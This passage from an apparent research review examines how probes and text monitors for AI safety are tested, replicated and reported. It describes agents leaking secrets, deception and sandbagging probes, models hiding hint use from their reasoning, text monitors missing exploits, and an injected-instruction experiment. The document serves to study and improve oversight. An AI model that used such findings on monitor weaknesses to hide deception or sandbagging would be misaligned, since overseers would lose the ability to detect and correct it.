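If the budget allows further replication, a second team may be more useful than extra seeds. Lakens points out that researchers who repeat their own experiment reduce the risk of a chance result but may repeat their systematic errors. An independent team that writes its own tasks and text-monitor prompt could find, for example, that the original prompt was unusually weak, which extra seeds would not reveal.

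## What confirmatory tests of probes have found and how they were reported

As of November 2026, no published test appears to combine newly trained models, blinding, and a comparison of a probe with a text monitor, though some recent safety studies have one or two of these. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) retrained a detector from new seeds to see whether an interpretability finding about it would recur, but the finding was not about whether a probe beats a text monitor. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a preregistered replication of a scenario about hiding a pending tool call, has no probe. It withheld the condition labels from its judges and human rater, although content or style sometimes gave the condition away.

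*Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) has no confirmatory test of a probe, but it confirmed a weakness of text monitors in a preregistered replication. When an agent used an exploit that the more capable monitor had not been told about, the monitor usually described the action correctly but did not judge it to be manipulation. A smaller monitor reliably flagged the same exploit but gave false reasons. In such a case the evidence is already in the text, so a probe that caught the exploit would not have shown that activations contain information that the text lacks.

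Outside AI safety, *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) comes closer to the full design. It preregistered three blind evaluations, kept the results hidden until all the votes were in, and reported the main generator's win rate for each of three seeds. The seeds varied the samples drawn from a trained model, not its training. Still, the study suggests that combining blinding with seed-by-seed reporting is practical.

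### The nearest test of a probe's advantage

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* is the closest match among tests of safety monitors. It tests how well a probe, an untrained text monitor and a trained text classifier predict whether an agent's next call will leak a secret, and it scores all three on the same calls. It compares each leaking call only with calls from the same scenario and round, so a detector that only rates early rounds as risky gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The table shows the results on test episodes, with a dash where the study did not run the detector.

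| Detector | AUROC, Qwen3-32B | AUROC, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Probe on the agent's private reasoning | – | 0.91 |
| Untrained text monitor | 0.75 | – |
| Trained text classifier | 0.96 | – |

On Qwen3-32B, the probe leads the untrained monitor by 0.23 but the classifier by only 0.02, which is within the noise. According to the paper, most of the probe's lead over the untrained monitor comes from training on labelled calls.

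The study also committed to an analysis plan, an alarm threshold and a success criterion before collecting test episodes, but only for the reasoning probe on gpt-oss-20b. That probe caught 14 of 26 leaking calls and flagged 2.4% of the calls in episodes where the agent never leaked. With so few leaks, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The study ran no text monitor on those test episodes, so its comparison of probes with text monitors comes only from the part without a committed plan.

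The test episodes had already been scored for an earlier version of the work, written for a research sprint, so the author could have known roughly what to expect. No detector's weights or per-call threshold were fitted to those episodes. The labels come from an exact search for the secret string, so there was no labeller to blind. Both agents are existing models that were not retrained for the study.

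### A locked test that went against the probe

The most thoroughly documented confirmatory test of a probe concerns planning rather than misbehaviour. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asked whether a model's activations reveal what would have happened on the path it is about to reject. Each prompt describes a small graph with two opening moves, A and B, that lead along separate branches to rewards. Sion records the activations of the model, Gemma 4 31B, just before it answers with one letter. The probe must then identify the second state on the rejected branch from six candidates.

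Sion scored the graphs in related pairs and counted a pair as correct only if the probe was right on both graphs. Guessing independently, with a 1/6 chance of being right on each graph, would get 0.028 of the pairs correct. The test had 293 usable pairs from 200 families of graphs, above the preset minimums of 180 pairs and 100 families. The probe got about six pairs correct, an accuracy of 0.020.

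The preregistered hypothesis was that the probe would beat four baselines that might each find the answer without reading the rejected path from the activations.

| Baseline | Its accuracy | Probe minus baseline | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of the prompt's word vectors | 0.000 | +0.020 | +0.007 to +0.038 |
| Probe trained on shuffled answers (best of three) | 0.020 | 0.000 | −0.021 to +0.020 |
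| Seven text features plus the model's choice | 0.195 | −0.174 | −0.220 to −0.129 |
| Identifying four other states and choosing between the two left | 0.020 | +0.001 | −0.016 to +0.020 |

The hypothesis required all four of the probe's intervals to lie above zero. Only one did, so Sion declared the hypothesis not met. The baseline, which used text features and no activations, got about 57 pairs right.

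In the first row, the probe did no better than guessing, but it beat the average of the word vectors by a statistically significant margin because that baseline got no pairs right, so a study that had registered only that baseline would have reported a success.

Requiring all four comparisons to pass also means that adding comparisons does not raise the chance of a false success. A probe that does not truly beat one of the baselines would have to pass that comparison by chance, which happens at most about 2.5% of the time. However, the requirement lowers the chance of confirming a real effect. If each comparison had a 90% chance of passing and the four were independent, all four would pass only 66% of the time.

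Sion had good reason to expect the failure, because the probe had scored 0.030 on the development data and the text features 0.156, but ran the frozen version unchanged. The first attempt to record the test activations stopped at startup because of a wrong file path. The model had not yet processed any data, so repeating the attempt could not have favoured either outcome. The study reports both attempts, the second of which succeeded and cost 75 cents in computing.

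After the verdict, Sion declared the test set "consumed". Any repair would draw on how the probe had failed on those 293 pairs, so testing the repaired probe on them would no longer be confirmatory. Sion therefore looked for the cause of the failure in development data and labelled everything it found there exploratory.

The cause was at least partly the probe's design. It represented each candidate by the average vector of the tokens in its name, taken out of context, and such a probe could not reliably identify even states that the prompt stated outright. The failed test is therefore poor evidence that the activations lack the information. When Sion represented each candidate by the activation where the model read its name, accuracy on pairs rose to 0.69. But each branch had only one state at that depth, and a method that found the state on the chosen branch and picked the other one scored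 0.82. The task therefore could not show whether a probe read the rejected path or inferred it by elimination.

A redesigned task removed that shortcut by swapping which of two states on the rejected branch led to a reward. It also exposed a mistake in the planned statistics. With two possible answers, Sion had first assumed that guessing would get both members of a pair right 25% of the time, which is true only if the two guesses are independent. The correct answer flips within each pair, so a probe that always gives opposite answers to the two members will, by chance, get both right half the time and both wrong the other half. In a simulation, such a probe passed the original rule every time. Sion corrected the rule before recording any activations for the new task. The new rule compares accuracy on single graphs with 50%, and always giving opposite answers within a pair does not raise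 that accuracy.

The new probe also had to pass positive controls, tasks on which a working probe should succeed. It scored 0.40 on the first one, below the required 0.80, so Sion treated its result on the rejected path as inconclusive. With more training data and a different layer, it passed at 0.89. Its accuracy on the rejected path was then 0.521, not significantly above 0.5 (*p* = 0.18). Sion estimated that a new locked test would have about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one seen in development, and decided not to build the test.

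This test had a frozen protocol, a locked test set, a comparison on identical items and a full account of failed runs. But it used a single fixed model, and nobody was blinded. The seal on the test data relied on procedure and access logs, which an administrator could have bypassed. The text baseline was much simpler than a prompted language model. A capable text monitor might have solved the graph from its rules and scored far above 0.195.

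### A frozen endpoint on one held-out model

A second confirmatory test came from a researcher whose deception probes had failed. The researcher had trained linear probes on role-playing dialogues and applied them to sandbagging responses, using datasets from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. On all five models, the probes tended to rank deceptive responses below honest ones, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. Consistently reversed rankings are more surprising than random ones because they mean that the probes respond to some difference between deceptive and honest responses.

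The pooling rule was one possible cause. The probes averaged activations over the whole response, and the sandbagging responses had a rigid multiple-choice format that the dialogues lacked. The researcher therefore replaced each sandbagging response with one fixed sentence stating the same answer, and measured how this changed the AUROC when the probes averaged over the whole response and when they averaged over only the last four tokens. The researcher chose four tokens based on exploratory work on Llama-3.1-8B, then froze the endpoint, which was the difference between the two changes, and tested it on Llama-3.2-3B with 912 examples.

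| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same edit to the text raised the score under one pooling rule and lowered it under the other. The two changes differed by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). A replication that changed the pooling rule could therefore reverse a result, which is a good reason to freeze the rule. The test does not show that either probe works, because both still ranked honest responses as more deceptive with the fixed sentence.

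The interval comes from resampling the 912 examples with both fitted probes held fixed, so it leaves out the variation from refitting them on different training data. The training set had only 287 examples, and the interval's standard error is 0.025. If refitting added a standard deviation of 0.05 to the difference, the total standard error would be √(0.025² + 0.05²), or 0.056, and the interval would widen to roughly 0.29 to 0.51. It would reach zero only if refitting added a standard deviation of about 0.2. The direction of the result is therefore probably reliable for this model, but the reported precision is unreliable.

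The researcher later found a bug. Some training dialogues contained the start of the assistant's reply, and the code had treated the rest as a new message instead of a continuation. Fixing the bug changed the difference from 0.400 to 0.395. The researcher reported the new figure as a separate check and kept 0.400 as the result of the frozen test, a practice that guards against biased debugging even when a fix barely changes the result.

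The held-out model had played no part in choosing the four-token rule, but it was one of the five models in the original study, so the researcher already knew that its whole-response AUROC was about 0.22. The test also reused examples and had no text monitor, new training seeds or blinding. The lack of a text monitor is the biggest gap, because a score based only on which source dataset a question came from reached an AUROC of 0.946. The researcher does not know whether the probes use that clue, though the main pattern also appeared within each source dataset. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (Boxo, Neelappa and Raval) found that probes can lose much of their accuracy when such clues disappear.

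### A threshold that stopped working, and a list of 137 entries

A probe's advantage at a fixed false-positive rate also depends on that rate staying fixed. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how the rate changes when a developer updates the monitored model but keeps the old probe and threshold. They trained probes to flag harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and applied the same probes to the updated models. Their main set has 18 comparisons covering 16 public model updates, with five probe seeds each.

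In the first phase, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the second, it at least doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, though the AUROC barely changed (0.917 to 0.911). Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the threshold became too strict, and the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 74% to 37%, while the AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973.

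The AUROC can miss such failures because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose harmless prompts' scores are normally distributed and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so that 1% exceed it. If an update raises the scores of all prompts by 1.3 standard deviations, the order stays the same, but 15% of harmless prompts now exceed the threshold. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned the false-positive rate to its target in all nine comparisons of the first phase. This supports setting a new threshold for each trained model in a test across model seeds.

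Shire and Kim published a registry with 137 entries, of which 107 state a prediction. In the other 30, they only promised to report an outcome or describe something. Each prediction has a verdict, such as held, failed, refuted, undefined or withdrawn before running. Their paper groups entries under its main claims and counts the verdicts.

| Claim | Held | Did not hold | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
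| Updates shift the false-positive rate while the AUROC changes little | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| The mean and spread of harmless prompts' scores explain the shift | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Safety-oriented fine-tuning shifts the rate more than general fine-tuning | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Resetting the threshold repairs the rate; other repairs have limits | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| Estimating the rate from stored harmless prompts detects most harmful updates | 3 | 2 | 2 |

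Every claim has at least one prediction that did not hold, but someone who read only the abstract would not know this. The list makes selective reporting visible. If a team registers 107 predictions and publishes only the successes, readers can't tell how many failed. The list can't be totalled into a score because its entries differ in importance and many are related.

The list also shows which results are confirmatory. The striking figures on false-positive rates are labelled descriptive because no registered prediction covers them as the main result. In the first phase, eight of nine thresholds failed, and no written rule survives for how Shire and Kim picked the model pairs. They used a registered rule to pick the pairs in the second phase, where three of nine thresholds failed. Selection could account for some of the difference in failure rates, but the phases also differ in the kind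 of update and the input format, and the data cannot separate these causes.

Shire and Kim extracted some activations on one type of graphics chip and some on another. One of their failed entries was a registered rule that the two sets could differ by at most 0.0001 at any layer. The activations differed by more than that, although the effect on the false-positive rate was at most 0.3%. As the rule required, they extracted part of the data again and reran three analyses, which changed no verdicts.

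"Registered" here means committed to the researchers' own repository, and the paper identifies the entries that were not made before the result. The study has no text monitor or blinding, and the five seeds change only the probes. Each update is a public release that was trained once, so the results do not show how much the shift would vary if a developer repeated the training.

### What a report should contain

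Readers need both monitors' scores for every seed and the difference between them. The example below shows how the hypothetical team that retested its sabotage probe on six model seeds could report the result if one run had crashed and a backup seed had replaced it.

| Model seed | Status | AUROC, probe | AUROC, text monitor | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Valid | 0.91 | 0.85 | +0.06 |
| 2 | Valid | 0.88 | 0.87 | +0.01 |
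| 3 | Void: disk failure, not recoverable | – | – | – |
| Backup 1 | Valid, replaces seed 3 | 0.84 | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| 4 | Valid | 0.92 | 0.87 | +0.05 |
| 5 | Valid | 0.89 | 0.86 | +0.03 |
| 6 | Valid | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Mean of six valid seeds | Inconclusive | 0.885 | 0.863 | +0.022 (−0.010 to 0.054) |

The two columns show that the text monitor stays between 0.85 and 0.87 while the probe ranges from 0.84 to 0.92. Most of the variation therefore comes from the probe, and the team should look there for an explanation. From the advantages alone, a reader couldn't tell whether the probe or the text monitor was erratic.

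A void run should stay in the table, with the reason it was voided. If no run failed, the report should say so, because otherwise readers cannot tell whether there were no failures or the report left them out. *CleanScore* (2026), which tests a method for auditing benchmark scores, repeated four of its control experiments with three new training seeds each. It lists all sixteen runs, including the original four, and states that none of the new ones failed or had to be rerun.

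A confidence interval should be reported with a note on which sources of variation it includes. *Readable Is Not Steerable* warns that the intervals in two of its studies come from resampling test cases and leave out variation between seeds. *CleanScore* includes that variation. With four runs, it divides the standard deviation between runs by two to get the standard error of their mean, then multiplies this by a draw from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. If four runs of a monitor test had a standard deviation of 0.03, this part alone would give a 95% interval of about ±0.048. The interval is this wide because the standard deviation is itself uncertain with so few runs.

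Deviations from the protocol belong in a dated list, along with what the team knew at the time. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of probes that detect malicious instructions given to computer-using agents, reports five deviations and additions to a plan dated 24 April 2026. One deviation was to put an injected instruction in every attacked trajectory instead of a quarter of them, because the study was limited to 80 trajectories. The paper also reports that one planned measure could not work because the experiment replayed recorded actions. An injection could never change what the agent did, so the measured effect was exactly zero. Without that explanation, a reader could take the zero as evidence that the agent had resisted the attack.

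The most important details in an entry are the date and whether the labels were still sealed. The hypothetical team might write: "9 June, labels still sealed. The text monitor returned an empty answer on 14 episodes. The protocol does not cover this, so we counted them as refusals. After release, we calculated that this changed the mean advantage by +0.002."

A report of a confirmatory test should give the verdict under the original rule, even if another summary looks better. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* specified in advance that a new training seed would count as a replication only if every prediction in a set held on two metrics. It reports that one of the three new seeds replicated, rather than leading with the predictions that held for all three.

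Analyses the team thought of later can follow under their own heading, as with the corrected figure of 0.395 and Sion's redesigned task. Combining them with the main result would make the confirmatory part look larger than it was.

Finally, other researchers need the code and each monitor's score for each item. With item-level scores, someone who disagrees about refusals or the false-positive rate can recompute the result. *Hacking or Just Failing?* releases its monitors' individual judgements, along with commands that rebuild every table from them without calling a model. This is especially useful for text monitors that run on a company's servers, since the company may withdraw the model. Activations are harder to share because of their size. Sion published the probe weights but only the hashes of the two activation sets, which are about 3.4 gigabytes each, so anyone who wants to use the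 activations has to obtain or recreate them.

### Who repeats AI safety experiments

All the probe tests above come from the people who made the original claim or built the probe. Independent replication is rarer in AI safety, and much of what people say about it is anecdotal. In one online discussion, a researcher wrote that they and their colleagues were struggling to replicate several well-received safety papers. They said one paper was mostly false and owed its good statistics to a very specific evaluation setup, but declined to name it when asked. Others agreed that many papers do not replicate well. One added that papers often replicate only partly, and that whether this is a problem depends on what the paper claimed. Nobody listed the papers or said how many replications had been attempted, so the discussion can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

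The researcher estimated that a junior person could check a paper in 10 to 25 hours, and that about $200,000 a year would pay for a small team to check most of the important ones. One commenter said they would probably give at least $100,000 to an organisation that did this. Another offered $250 for an honest attempt to replicate the disputed paper, and $250 more if the replication failed. The extra $250 gives the replicator a reason to hope for failure, just as the original authors have a reason to hope for success. A flat fee would avoid this.

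The same researcher later recruited for the Second Look Fellowship, a summer programme in which early-career researchers replicate AI safety papers. *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*, an announcement from early 2026, lists a University of Chicago address for the fellowship and advertises for a full-time cofounder, so the effort was still small.

One of the fellowship's replications is relevant to text monitoring. Emmons et al. had studied when a model's chain of thought hides what influenced its answer. They gave Gemini models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong option. When the hint named the option, the models often followed it without mentioning it. When the models had to calculate the option from the hint, they rarely followed it, and when they did, the calculation appeared in their reasoning. If dangerous tasks are also too hard to do without written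 reasoning, a text monitor that reads the reasoning is more likely to catch them.

In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot (2026) repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families. With simple hints, every model gave the hinted answer without disclosing the hint more often than it gave that answer with no hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that required calculation, the largest increase was 5 points, for Qwen3-32B. The pattern therefore extends beyond Gemini, but its size on easy tasks varies so much between models that a result for one is a poor guide to another. Dhoot notes that the experiment cannot show whether models ignored the harder hints because they could not work them out or because they were less inclined to follow them.

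Dhoot used a language model to judge whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, and limited the experiment to 60 questions, all of which the model could answer correctly in at least two of four attempts. This excludes questions on which a model picks the hinted option because it doesn't know the answer. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the filter roughly halved how often the model followed the harder hints, moving the result in the direction that the original paper predicted. Dhoot therefore also reports the unfiltered rate, which is close to the original figure. Reporting both rates separates two questions that replications often confuse: whether the original procedure gives the same numbers again, and whether the claim survives a better procedure.

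The fellowship's organisers plan to rerun such experiments whenever a new frontier model comes out, starting with one part-time undergraduate and a budget of up to $5,000 per paper. They found that writing up a replication can take longer than the engineering. They also say there is a lack of incentives, since a rerun is unlikely to become a full publication. Some experiments are hard to rerun because newer models were trained on the original paper and recognise the scenario.

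A probe's advantage would be harder for such a programme to test, because outsiders can send prompts to GPT-5.5 but cannot read its activations. An independent team would have to work with open-weight models or get access from a developer. The easiest independent check would use someone else's saved transcripts, activations and labels to refit the probe and try a better text monitor, but it would not test the model's training or the choice of tasks.
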